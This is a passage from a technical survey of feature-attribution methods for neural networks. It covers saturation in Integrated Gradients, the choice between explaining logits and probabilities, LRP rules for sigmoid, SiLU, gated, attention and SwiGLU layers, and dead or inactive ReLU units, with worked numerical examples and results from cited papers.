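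Besides saturation, how a network computes its answer can matter as much to attributions as the answer itself, and nobody knows how a trained network computes its answers. Hao built two networks for the "ab" task and repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring letter until the string contained none of the four pairs. The best possible order removes 42.7% of the string on average, and a random order removes 96.1%. On the counting network, with a mild u of 0.7, following the Integrated Gradients scores removed 47.5% and following the gradient × input scores removed 65.7%. On the other network, which solves the same task by simulating a finite-state machine, the figures were 94.9% and 96.0%, about the same as random deletion. Only occlusion, at 52.6%, did much better there.

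### Saturation in trained networks

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* also reports early measurements on trained networks. The paper tested GoogleNet, a 22-layer image classifier from 2014, on 30 random photographs scaled from black (α = 0) to full brightness (α = 1). The probability of the top class flattened out for every image, and for most by about α = 0.2. The scores before the final softmax and the activations in the layers below also flattened, so the output layer alone couldn't explain the flattening.

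GoogleNet classified a photograph as a reflex camera with probability 0.994, but the pixels with the largest gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.997, so the prediction didn't require those pixels.

An LSTM language model behaved similarly. It gave the word "than" a probability of 0.53 after "the shareholders claimed more". Integrated Gradients gave "more" a score of 0.66, while the gradient gave it −0.0009. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a drug target, the flat region was much smaller, covering only the last tenth of the path. Saturation was common in these old networks, but the measurements don't show how common it is in current models.

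### How much the flat part of the path contributes

Integrated Gradients repairs the zero because of the chain rule. As α moves the input from the baseline toward x, the output changes at the rate

dS/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives the total change in output on the left and the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores on the right. If the output changed, the gradient must have been nonzero somewhere on the path, and the integral includes that gradient.

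In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) used 2,500 ImageNet photographs to test whether the scores come mainly from the steep part of the path. They split each path at the point where the output had made 90% of its total rise and computed a separate map for each part. The deletion score in the table is the effect of removing the highest-ranked pixels minus the effect of removing the lowest-ranked ones, so higher is better.

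| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average α at the split | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Size of the flat part's map relative to the steep part's | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Cosine similarity of the flat part's map to the full map | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Cosine similarity of the steep part's map to the full map | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Deletion score, full map | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
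| Deletion score, steep part only | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Deletion score, flat part only | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.081 |

The flat part accounts for only 10% of the change in output but contributes most of the map. This is possible because dS/dα is a sum over all features, so it can be zero while individual terms are large, as long as the positive and negative ones cancel. The output has stopped changing along the path but may still be steep in other directions, so "saturated" here does not imply a gradient of zero.

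Miglani and colleagues therefore proposed Split Integrated Gradients, which keeps only the steep part. Its scores add up to 90% of the change in output. It did modestly better than the full method in the deletion test on all three networks, by 11% to 17%, and its maps were more stable under small perturbations of the image. The flat part's own deletion score was well above zero, the value for an uninformative ranking, so the discarded gradients contained some information.

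### Other weights and other paths

Splitting the path at 90% is a crude rule. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, instead weight every point by how fast the output is changing there:

(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ · dS/dα dα

They also place more steps where the output changes quickly. On 5,000 ImageNet images and three networks, their method beat Integrated Gradients, Split Integrated Gradients and two other path methods in all twelve comparisons. On ResNet-101, the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) was 0.181 for Integrated Gradients, 0.148 for Split Integrated Gradients and 0.108 for their method. Much of the gain came from the placement of the steps. In a separate test that added pixels back, the new weights alone raised the score from 0.513 to 0.546, and the new placement raised it to 0.586.

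The method doesn't keep completeness, although Walker and colleagues state that it does. By the chain rule above, its scores add up to the integral of (dS/dα)². For F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the integral is 2, while the output changes by 1. Doubling the network's output would also quadruple the scores, so they can be used to rank features but not to measure how much each one contributes to the output.

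The weighting assumes that gradients don't matter where the output isn't changing along the path. This assumption fails for the linear model S = x₁ − x₂. At (1, 1), with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the features scores of 1 and −1. These are correct, because removing x₁ lowers the output by 1 and removing x₂ raises it by 1. Integrated Decision Gradients gives both features 0, because the output stays at 0 along the whole path. If strong evidence for a class and equally strong evidence against it cancelled in this way, the attribution map would show neither.

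Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, replace the straight line used by Integrated Gradients with a curve that avoids steep regions as far as possible. They trained a small ReLU network to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points. The network's output was nearly constant within each cloud, but Integrated Gradients gave very different scores to points in the same cloud, depending on how the straight line crossed the boundary between the clouds. The curved paths gave more uniform scores and also outperformed the other methods tested when the researchers masked the top-ranked pixels of photographs.

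Salek and Enguehard justify their choice of path with a new axiom that the absolute values of the scores should add up to the absolute change in output, so that scores never cancel. They present a proof that their paths satisfy it, but the model S = x₁ − x₂ is a counterexample. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives scores of 1 and −1, whose absolute values add up to 2, while the output doesn't change. The axiom therefore shouldn't count as a reason to prefer the method, though the experimental results don't depend on it.

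Two methods from 2026 are designed to reduce noise along the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds the image's large structures first and its fine details later. A straight path adds both at the same rate and can pick up erratic gradients from the details. In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) average over many baselines drawn from the straight path. They prove that this is equivalent to weighting each point by the probability that the baseline lies before it. If the baselines are spread evenly, the weight is α, so the points nearest the input count most, which is where image networks tend to be flat.

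Kamalov and colleagues also show that this weighting cuts the variance from gradient noise to one third. But the weights average only ½, so if the gradient is constant along the path, the scores are halved. That alone would cut the variance to one quarter, so the noise has increased relative to the scores.

These methods don't establish when Integrated Gradients is reliable on newer architectures. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) kept only the pixels that each attribution method ranked highest, retrained the network's final layer on the resulting images and measured the network's accuracy. On ResNet-50, methods with a baseline generally did best. On Swin-T, an image transformer, Integrated Gradients was barely distinguishable from a random ranking.

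They offer two explanations. The first is that a long flat stretch of the path dominates the average gradient. They support this by noting that gradient × input, which uses only the end of the path, performed about as well. The second is that features cancel each other out. For S = (x₁ − x₂)², Integrated Gradients gives both features 0 at (1, 1), although removing either one changes the output. Adding noise to the points on the path largely restored performance, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. Attribution patching, which scores the internal parts of language models, has a similar saturation problem (*EAP-GP*, 2025).

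### Explaining a probability or a logit

A classifier's last layer produces one unbounded score sₖ for each class k, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

With two classes, softmax is a sigmoid of the difference between the two logits. Attribution methods can explain either the logit or the probability, but *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) notes that they often don't distinguish clearly between the two.

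The choice can change the scores enormously. Suppose a classifier computes s = 5x₁ + 5x₂ and p = σ(s). At the baseline (0, 0) the logit is 0 and the probability is 0.5. At the input (1, 1) they are 10 and 0.99995. By symmetry, both features get the same score:

| Method | Score of each feature for the logit | Score of each feature for the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 5 | 0.0002 |
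| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 0.25 |
| Occlusion | 5 | 0.007 |

Occlusion uses no gradients, but it also misses nearly all of the change in the probability. Either feature alone raises the probability above 0.99, so removing one has little effect.

With more than two classes, the probability also brings in the other classes. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out the gradient of the softmax, which one can rearrange as

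∂p_c/∂xᵢ = p_c · Σ_{k≠c} pₖ · (∂s_c/∂xᵢ − ∂sₖ/∂xᵢ)

The probabilities pₖ of the other classes add up to 1 − p_c, so the gradient shrinks toward zero as the network becomes confident. The bracket compares the feature's effect on the chosen class with its effect on each of the other classes. A feature that raises all logits equally gets a score of zero for the probability, however large its score for the logit. Cai and colleagues prove that a feature can raise a class's logit and still get a negative score for that class's probability, if it raises the other classes' logits more.

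Adding the same function of the input to every logit changes no probability, and the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities. Two training runs could therefore produce networks that make identical predictions but have very different attribution maps computed from the logits. Lerma and Lucas see this as an argument against using logits for attribution.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) shows both problems in Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layers by weighting each feature map by its average gradient. In a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the heatmap computed from the "tiger cat" logit also highlighted the dog, while the one computed from the probability didn't. For a photograph of an axolotl that ResNet-18 classified with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, the probability heatmap vanished, but the logit heatmap was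 fine.

The axolotl probably disappeared from the heatmap because of rounding, since single-precision arithmetic rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ to 1. Shrinking every score by the same factor wouldn't have removed it, because the heatmap's colours are scaled to the largest score.

In Integrated Gradients, the shrinkage differs from point to point along the path, so it affects the ranking. It can help when the probability rises from near 0 to near 1, because the softmax then suppresses the gradients at the flat end of the path, much as Split Integrated Gradients does. Miglani and colleagues caution that this works only if the probability approaches 1. Lerma and Lucas recommend logits for methods that use a single gradient, such as Grad-CAM, and probabilities for methods that integrate along a path.

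There are also ways to avoid the choice. The table compares four quantities, with Dₖ short for the bracket ∂s_c/∂xᵢ − ∂sₖ/∂xᵢ:

| Quantity explained | Gradient | Shrinks as p_c approaches 1 | Depends on a term shared by all logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, s_c | ∂s_c/∂xᵢ | no | yes |
| Probability, p_c | p_c · Σ pₖDₖ | yes | no |
| Log-probability, ln p_c | Σ pₖDₖ | yes | no |
| Log-odds, ln(p_c/(1 − p_c)) | Σ pₖDₖ / (1 − p_c) | no | no |

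Taking the logarithm of the probability p_c doesn't help much. At any single input, the gradient of log p_c is the gradient of p_c divided by p_c, so the two heatmaps are the same after scaling. This is why Lerma and Lucas saw hardly any difference between them with Grad-CAM but did see one with a version that integrates along a path. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying data with missing parts, uses the logit instead of the log-probability because the log-probability's gradient shrinks. Cai adds the logit and the log-probability, which avoids blank maps. When the network is very confident, however, the log-probability's contribution fades and only the logit map remains, including any rival classes it highlights.

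The log-odds avoid both problems, because dividing by 1 − p_c turns the weights on the rivals into proportions that always add up to 1. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which traces a language model's outputs to its training documents, compares the log-odds with the usual cross-entropy loss for the same reason. It also points out that the log-odds keep the gradient from shrinking only at the last step, between the logits and the output. The same limit applies to feature attributions. The log-odds can't restore a gradient already lost in earlier layers, and in GoogleNet the logits themselves had gone flat.

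## Relevance propagation through activations other than ReLU

Saturation distorts LRP less than gradient × input, because LRP's multiplier f(z)/z shrinks only slowly where tanh flattens out. With some activation functions, however, this ratio causes problems when z is close to zero.

### The condition f(0) = 0

LRP passes relevance through an activation function unchanged, then divides it among the unit's inputs in proportion to their contributions to the net input z. This makes sense only if a unit with no net input also has no output to explain, so f(0) must be 0. ReLU, tanh, GELU and SiLU meet this condition. For the last three, the ratio f(z)/z approaches the slope at zero as z approaches zero, which is 1 for tanh and ½ for GELU and SiLU. But a sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 at z = 0, and a softplus unit with β = 1 outputs about 0.69. Near z = 0, LRP therefore divides a positive amount of relevance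 among contributions that sum to almost zero, and the size of f(z)/z has no upper limit.

Two sigmoid units are enough to show the effect:

S = σ(x₁ − x₂) + σ(x₁ + x₂)

At x₁ = 1.005 and x₂ = 0.995, the pre-activations are 0.01 and 2, and the output is 0.502 + 0.881 = 1.383. Setting both inputs to zero would lower the first unit's output by only 0.0025 and the second's by 0.381, so the explanation should depend almost entirely on the second unit. But the first unit's ratio is 0.5025/0.01 = 50.25, while the second's is 0.44. The LRP scores are

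x₁: 1.005 · (50.25 + 0.44) = 50.9

x₂: 0.995 · (−50.25 + 0.44) = −49.6

The scores add up to the output, 1.383, but they come almost entirely from the unit that hardly matters. They are also unstable. Swapping the values of the two inputs lowers the output only to 1.378, but changes the scores to −49.1 and 50.4.

Ancona and colleagues suspect that this is why LRP failed on their sigmoid and softplus networks, where the scores concentrated on a few features. A later section covers those experiments.

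### What the stabiliser costs

The constant ε in the denominator limits the ratio to f(z)/(|z| + ε) in size. In the two-unit example it has these effects:

| ε | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Relevance absorbed by ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.9 | −49.6 | 0% |
| 0.001 | 46.4 | −45.0 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | −4.1 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 57% |

Setting ε to 0.001, as in Hao's LSTM experiments, hardly helps here. The scores look reasonable only at ε = 1, where more than half of the relevance is lost. This includes a third of the second unit's relevance, even though that unit's ratio needed no correction.

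Arras and colleagues point out that the choice of ε is somewhat arbitrary and that it can add noise or weaken the explanation. Computing LRP as a modified gradient removes the division from the linear layers, so they need no ε. The ratio f(z)/z remains at each activation function, but for GELU and SiLU it is a problem only at exactly z = 0, where the software can replace the undefined 0/0 with 0. Replacing that single value doesn't help with sigmoid, whose ratio is already about 50 at z = 0.01.

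### Measuring from a baseline or subtracting f(0)

DeepLIFT avoids the problem by explaining only the change from a baseline. With a zero baseline, both units in the example have a baseline output of 0.5, so the multipliers are (0.5025 − 0.5)/0.01 = 0.25 and (0.8808 − 0.5)/2 = 0.19. The scores are 0.443 for x₁ and −0.059 for x₂. They add up to the change in output, 0.383, and are close to the occlusion scores of 0.383 and −0.081.

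Another repair is to subtract f(0) from the activation function and add the missing constant to the next layer's biases:

Σⱼ wₖⱼf(zⱼ) + bₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼ[f(zⱼ) − f(0)] + (bₖ + Σⱼ wₖⱼf(0))

The network still computes the same function, but the new activation function passes through zero. In the example, LRP now gives the inputs the same scores as DeepLIFT, because neither unit has a bias.

The two repairs give different results when a unit has a bias. A single unit σ(x − 4) outputs 0.731 at x = 5 and 0.018 at x = 0. DeepLIFT gives x the difference, 0.713. LRP with the shifted sigmoid gives x a score of 1.155, which is more than the whole output. The bias gets −0.924 and the constant gets 0.5, so the scores still sum to 0.731. Subtracting f(0) therefore keeps LRP scores from blowing up, but biases still distort them.

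Each method sends the relevance of the constant f(0) to a different place. Plain LRP passes it to the unit's inputs, which inflates their scores. If f(0) is first subtracted from the activation, its relevance goes to the biases of the next layer. In DeepLIFT, it is part of the baseline output S(x̄), which the method never distributes.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, count the biases' share of the relevance as preserved, although it never reaches the inputs. Arras and colleagues suggest testing an LRP implementation by setting all of the model's biases to zero and checking that the scores add up to the logit, as they should.

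Forcing the scores to add up in a network with biases can do harm. Achtibat and colleagues describe how two ways of doing so can go wrong:

- Dividing the bias's share equally among the inputs can give relevance to an input whose value is zero. The next step down then divides by zero.
- Leaving the bias out of the denominator can reverse signs. Suppose a unit's only input contributes −1 and its bias contributes 3, so z = 2. Without the bias, the input's share is −1/−1 = 1. It receives all of the unit's positive relevance, although it lowered the unit's output.

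### GELU and SiLU

GELU, zΦ(z), and SiLU, zσ(z), both pass through zero. Dividing them by z leaves Φ(z) and σ(z), which always lie between 0 and 1, so LRP stays numerically stable at these functions. *RelP* (2025), which applies LRP to the internal components of language models, uses the same rule for both functions.

SiLU is itself a small gated unit, in which σ(z) scales the signal z. Its slope has two terms:

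f′(z) = σ(z) + z · σ(z)(1 − σ(z))

The first term is the effect of changing the signal while σ(z) stays fixed, and the second is the effect of changing σ(z). LRP uses only the first. At z = −2 the terms are 0.119 and −0.210, so LRP's multiplier is 0.119 while the slope is −0.091. Raising z brings the negative signal closer to zero, which raises the output, but it also lets more of that signal through, which lowers the output by more. LRP's multiplier and the slope have opposite signs wherever the slope is negative, which is below about −1.28 for SiLU and −0.75 for GELU.

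Which sign is right depends on the question. For a single unit S = SiLU(x) at x = −2, the output is −0.238:

| Question | Answer | Method that gives it |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if x rises slightly? | The output falls, at a rate of 0.091 | Gradient |
| What does x = −2 contribute compared with x = 0? | −0.238 | LRP; also DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and occlusion with a zero baseline |
| What does x = −2 contribute compared with x = −1? | +0.031 | DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of −1 |

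Gradient × input gives x a score of +0.182, which is not the answer to any of these questions. It multiplies the slope at −2 by the input, −2, even though the slope changes sign between −2 and 0. LRP gives the correct sign only for a zero baseline. For any other baseline, a method that lets the user choose the baseline is a better choice.

Methods can also disagree on sign when no activation function outputs negative values. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model with three variables. Because they knew the governing equations, they could derive separate reference answers for sensitivity and contribution. They found that sign was the clearest difference between sensitivity methods and contribution methods. A difference in sign therefore does not necessarily mean that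 either method is wrong.

### LSTM gates

In an LSTM, each gate is a separate unit that multiplies a signal such as tanh(u) by σ(v). As with DeepLIFT, giving the product's full relevance to both factors would count it twice, so LRP needs a rule for dividing it between them.

Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, tested the "signal-take-all" rule. Where a gate multiplies a signal, the rule treats the gate as a constant and passes all of the relevance to the signal. This conserves relevance, apart from the shares of biases and ε. They justify the rule with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its slopes at a nearby reference point, in this case the nearest point where the product is zero. Since the gate's sigmoid is never zero, only the signal can make the product zero, so the signal gets all the relevance. The argument is exact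 if the signal passes through a ReLU, but only approximate for tanh, because tanh saturates.

They compared signal-take-all with three other rules. One gives half to each factor. The others divide the relevance in proportion to the two pre-activations or to their absolute values. For the test, they trained 50 tiny LSTMs, each with one memory cell and 17 parameters, to add two numbers from a sequence of otherwise irrelevant ones:

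| Rule | Correlation of score with value, first number | Correlation, second number | Share of relevance on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 99.95% |
| Equal halves | 0.29 | 0.51 | 54% |
| Proportional | 0.01 | 0.10 | 18% |
| Proportional, absolute values | 0.07 | 0.12 | 18% |

In a second test, an LSTM classified film reviews by sentiment. Deleting the words that signal-take-all ranked highest reduced accuracy about as much as deleting those that occlusion ranked highest. Deleting the words ranked highest by the other three rules reduced accuracy little more than deleting words at random. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) also found that signal-take-all consistently beat other recent rules on standard LSTMs.

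The condition f(0) = 0, which the sigmoid does not meet, probably explains part of this result. When a sigmoid gate receives relevance, LRP passes it to the gate's inputs by dividing by the pre-activation, which may be close to zero even though the gate is half open.

### Attention and SwiGLU

Transformers also multiply signals, at two points in each attention layer. The layer first multiplies vectors called queries and keys to compute match scores, which a softmax turns into attention weights. It then multiplies these weights by vectors called values, one for each word, and sums the results to get each word's new representation.

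*XAI for Transformers* (2022) proposes conservative propagation, which treats the attention weights and the scaling factor in normalisation layers as constants. This conserves relevance up to biases and ε, but attention passes all of it to the values and none to the queries and keys, much as in signal-take-all.

AttnLRP splits a product's relevance equally between its two factors. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule from the Shapley value, which averages a factor's contribution over all orders of adding the factors. With a zero baseline, the product stays at zero until the second factor is added, so that factor contributes the whole product. Each factor comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets half of the relevance.

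The attention weights' half then has to pass through the softmax, which violates the same condition as sigmoid. If all N match scores are zero, the softmax still outputs 1/N for each word. On LLaMa 2-7b, passing relevance through the softmax unchanged produced scores of around 10¹⁵ in size, while AttnLRP's scores stayed between −4 and 4. AttnLRP avoids the blow-up by using gradient × input at this layer, where xᵢ is a match score, sᵢ the resulting attention weight and Rᵢ the weight's relevance:

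relevance of xᵢ = xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

The rest of the relevance goes to an implicit bias, and the amount depends on the match scores. For instance, if the scores are all equal, the relevance that reaches them adds up to zero.

| Method | Relevance of a product | Held constant | Relevance lost to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | All to the signal | LSTM gates | Biases, ε |
| Conservative propagation | All to the values | Attention weights, normalisation scale | Biases, ε |
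| AttnLRP | Half to each factor | Normalisation scale | Biases, ε, softmax |

SwiGLU computes u · SiLU(v). AttnLRP assigns half of the product's relevance to u and half to SiLU(v), then passes the second half through SiLU to v unchanged. This last step is numerically stable because SiLU(0) = 0. *MambaLRP* (2024) uses the same two rules for Mamba, a newer recurrent architecture.

With u = 3 and v = 2, the output is 5.28, and the methods divide it as follows:

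| Method | Score of u | Score of v | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, SiLU(v) held constant | 5.28 | 0 | 5.28 |
| LRP, equal halves | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 2.34 | 2.94 | 5.28 |
| Occlusion | 5.28 | 5.28 | 10.57 |
| Gradient × input | 5.28 | 6.54 | 11.83 |

Equal halves come close to Integrated Gradients here, while the constant gate gives v nothing, although removing v would reduce the output to zero.

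The Taylor argument for signal-take-all doesn't apply to SwiGLU, which multiplies u by SiLU(v). Unlike a sigmoid, SiLU(v) can be zero, so either factor can make the product zero. SiLU(v) can also be negative or very large. Calling SiLU(v) the gate and u the signal is therefore mostly a convention.

### The case against constant gates

A gate can carry information that appears nowhere else. Arras and colleagues showed this in 2019 with a game in which coins count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. They trained a simplified LSTM to predict the final reward. The network stored the moneybag pickup in its memory and used that memory to open the input gate of a coin counter. Signal-take-all gave relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag. The equal and proportional rules both gave the moneybag relevance.

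Signal-take-all also did worse on the arithmetic tasks when the LSTMs had more memory cells. Arras and colleagues suspect that these larger networks used the gates to store the numbers themselves.

For language models, the most direct evidence comes from Achtibat and colleagues. They started with a version of conservative propagation that also treats SiLU(v) and the router's weights as constants, then switched to AttnLRP's rules one type of layer at a time. The models' weights stayed the same, so the differences come only from the attribution rules. The first two columns below are deletion scores, where higher is better. The third is the share of questions for which the highest-scoring word was part of the correct answer.

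| AttnLRP rules used in | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia | LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | Mixtral 8x7b, questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layers | 7.85 | 1.72 | 0.50 |
| Attention | 9.49 | 2.09 | 0.70 |
| Attention and SwiGLU | 10.93 | 2.50 | 0.78 |
| Attention, SwiGLU and router | – | – | 0.96 |

On LLaMa 2, changing how relevance is propagated through SwiGLU helped nearly as much as changing how it is propagated through attention. For comparison, Integrated Gradients scored 4.05 on Wikipedia and gradient × input scored 0.18. On an image transformer without gated feed-forward layers, AttnLRP scored only slightly higher than conservative propagation (6.19 versus 6.06) when both used the same noise-reducing rule for linear layers.

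Holding attention weights constant does better in other tests. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with occlusion on BERT. Conservative propagation agreed better with occlusion, and holding the attention weights constant helped most in the middle and late layers. This doesn't contradict the deletion scores, because occlusion removes one word at a time while the deletion test removes many. BERT has no gated feed-forward layers, so the comparison didn't test SwiGLU.

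The results also vary between model families. In 2025, Arras and colleagues tested whether attributions pointed to the subject of a sentence when a model chose between a singular and a plural verb. The table shows how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens (words or pieces of words) belonged to the subject:

| Model | LRP, attention weights constant | AttnLRP | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
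| BERT-base | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.292 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.262 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.365 |

The researchers could not explain why AttnLRP was outperformed on GPT-2. GPT-2 and BERT both use GELU without gates, so the activation function can't be the reason.

Equal splitting is also flawed because, as You et al. show, the relevance each factor gets depends on the order in which the network multiplies them. For 2 · 3 · 4 = 24, the factors get 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (2 · 3) · 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 · (3 · 4). SwiGLU has the same ambiguity because it multiplies u by SiLU(v), which is itself the product v · σ(v). AttnLRP gives u and v half each, but splitting (u · v) · σ(v) evenly at both multiplications would give u a quarter and v three quarters.

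Later work has kept both approaches. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), the 2026 method DAVE holds the attention weights and normalisation statistics constant, as conservative propagation does. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) keeps AttnLRP's equal split and also scores the model's weights and biases, which makes the biases' share visible. *Revisiting LRP* argues that all earlier versions violate conservation for another reason, because they ignore the positional encoding, which tells a transformer the order of the words.

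Neither approach is safe for the sigmoid gates in models such as Qwen3.5. Holding them constant could hide a moneybag, while equal halves could bring back the blow-up. Subtracting f(0) suggests a compromise for a signal s and a gate σ(v):

s · σ(v) = ½s + s · (σ(v) − ½)

The first term depends only on the signal, and the second can be split equally between the signal and the gate. The gate's relevance then shrinks to zero as v does, so the ratio stays bounded. The gate's score would measure its effect compared with a half-open gate, but experiments would need to test whether this gives more faithful attributions.

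## Inactive and dead ReLU units

ReLU avoids the trouble that LRP has with sigmoid gates, because ReLU's ratio f(z)/z never exceeds 1. For every negative pre-activation, however, both the ratio and the slope are 0, so the unit passes back neither gradient nor relevance. Whether this zero attribution is correct depends partly on how often the unit outputs zero. An inactive unit outputs zero on the input being explained but may respond to others, while a dead unit outputs zero on every input in the data.

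### How units die and how many are dead

A ReLU unit learns only from inputs that activate it. The gradient of the training loss L with respect to one of its weights is

∂L/∂wⱼᵢ = (∂L/∂f(zⱼ)) · f′(zⱼ) · xᵢ

and f′(zⱼ) is 0 whenever zⱼ is negative. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(0.5x + 0.1), where x always lies between 0 and 1, and one oversized training step lowers its bias to −0.9. The pre-activation is now negative for every x, so the unit's gradient is zero on all the data and gradient descent can't bring it back. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, doesn't help either. If it shrinks the weight and the bias by the same factor, z keeps its sign, and if it shrinks only the weight, z stays negative too. Units in higher layers have a better chance of recovery, because the layers below them keep changing and may start to send them inputs that activate them.

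Researchers can measure the share of dead units by running the network on a large sample and counting the units that never activate. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis did this in *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) for OPT, a family of language models that have 125 million to 66 billion parameters and use ReLU in their feed-forward layers. Their sample of over 20 million tokens included encyclopedia articles, forum posts, code, mathematics and legal texts. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the units never activated. The dead units were all in the first half of the network, and larger models generally had more of them.

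The 350-million-parameter model was an exception and had no dead units. It normalises signals after each attention and feed-forward block, while the other models normalise them before. This difference may be the reason, but one model isn't enough evidence to be sure.

A unit counts as dead here if it never activated on a sample of 20 million tokens. If tokens were independent, a unit that activates on average once in 6.7 million tokens would have a 5% chance of never activating in such a sample. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some of their dead units may respond to very rare patterns. This is plausible because many live units in the same part of the network are highly specialised. In the largest model, 5,351 units each detect only one to five tokens, usually variants of one word. The counts also don't apply to current language models, most of which use SwiGLU, which rarely produces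 exact zeros.

### Dead units in an attribution

Removing a dead unit doesn't change the output for any input in the data, so a score of zero for that unit is correct on those inputs. But the unit may be active on baselines, points on an Integrated Gradients path, or images with blanked-out patches, because these are usually not in the data.

For example, suppose S = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and x₁ + x₂ is at least 1 throughout the data. The unit is dead, but it outputs 1 at the all-zero baseline. Integrated Gradients therefore gives each feature a score of −½ at the input (1, 1), and the two scores together correctly account for the fall in output from 1 to 0. Whether this fall matters depends on whether the network will ever receive an input like the baseline.

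### Suppressed effects

An inactive unit can hide an effect even on ordinary inputs. Take y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at x = (1, 3). The pre-activation is −2, so y = 0. Removing x₂ would raise y to 1, so x₂ is suppressing the effect of x₁. The methods give these scores:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, LRP | 0 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale), Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
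| Integrated Gradients, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | −1 |
| Occlusion | 0 | −1 |
| Shapley value, baseline (0, 0) | ½ | −½ |

The gradient is zero, which correctly reflects sensitivity, since no tiny change to either feature would affect y. Integrated Gradients also gives both features a score of 0, because z = −2α at every point on the path from zero, so the unit never switches on. Completeness can't be used to choose between these scores and (½, −½), because both pairs add up to 0.

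A baseline of (1, 0) reveals the suppression, but choosing it requires knowing which feature to reset. Occlusion also detects the suppression in this example but misses it when two features suppress the same unit. In ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) at (1, 3, 3), removing either x₂ or x₃ alone leaves the unit off, so both get a score of 0.

*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimates how common such conflicts are in networks trained on tabular data. On average, 49% of the units in ordinary multilayer networks were inactive despite having nonzero inputs, compared with 30% in FT-Transformers, a transformer design for tabular data. These figures may overstate the problem, because they would also count a unit like ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1), which is inactive although nothing is being suppressed.

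### Scoring opposing influences separately

Dejl and colleagues designed the CAFE (Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations) method to recover suppressed effects. It runs forward through the network and keeps two totals for every unit, one for the influences that push it up and one for those that push it down. In the example, these totals are 1 and 3. At the activation function, CAFE computes the effect each total would have alone and the effect they have together. A backward pass then divides the results among the features, with separate scores for the biases.

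A constant c between 0 and 1 sets how much the suppressed effects count. In the example, the two features score 0 and 0 when c = 0, ½ and −½ when c = ½, and 1 and −1 when c = 1. The scores are complete for every c, and the method takes about as long to run as other gradient-based methods.

Dejl and colleagues tested CAFE by perturbing the inputs and measuring infidelity, which is how badly the scores predicted the change in output. The table shows their results for multilayer networks and large perturbations. Lower infidelity is better, and only numbers in the same row are comparable.

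| Dataset | Integrated Gradients | CAFE, c = 0 | CAFE, c = ½ | CAFE, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 30.23 | 32.43 | 29.85 | 29.75 |
| HELOC (home loans) | 36.30 | 38.45 | 30.23 | 29.84 |
| Adult (income) | 51.927 | 51.848 | 51.836 | 51.839 |
| German credit | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| Titanic (survival) | 11.46 | 11.85 | 11.29 | 11.96 |
| MIMIC-IV (hospital records) | 4.88 | 5.04 | 4.50 | 4.97 |
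| Covertype (forests) | 1681.93 | 1682.70 | 1661.20 | 1687.21 |

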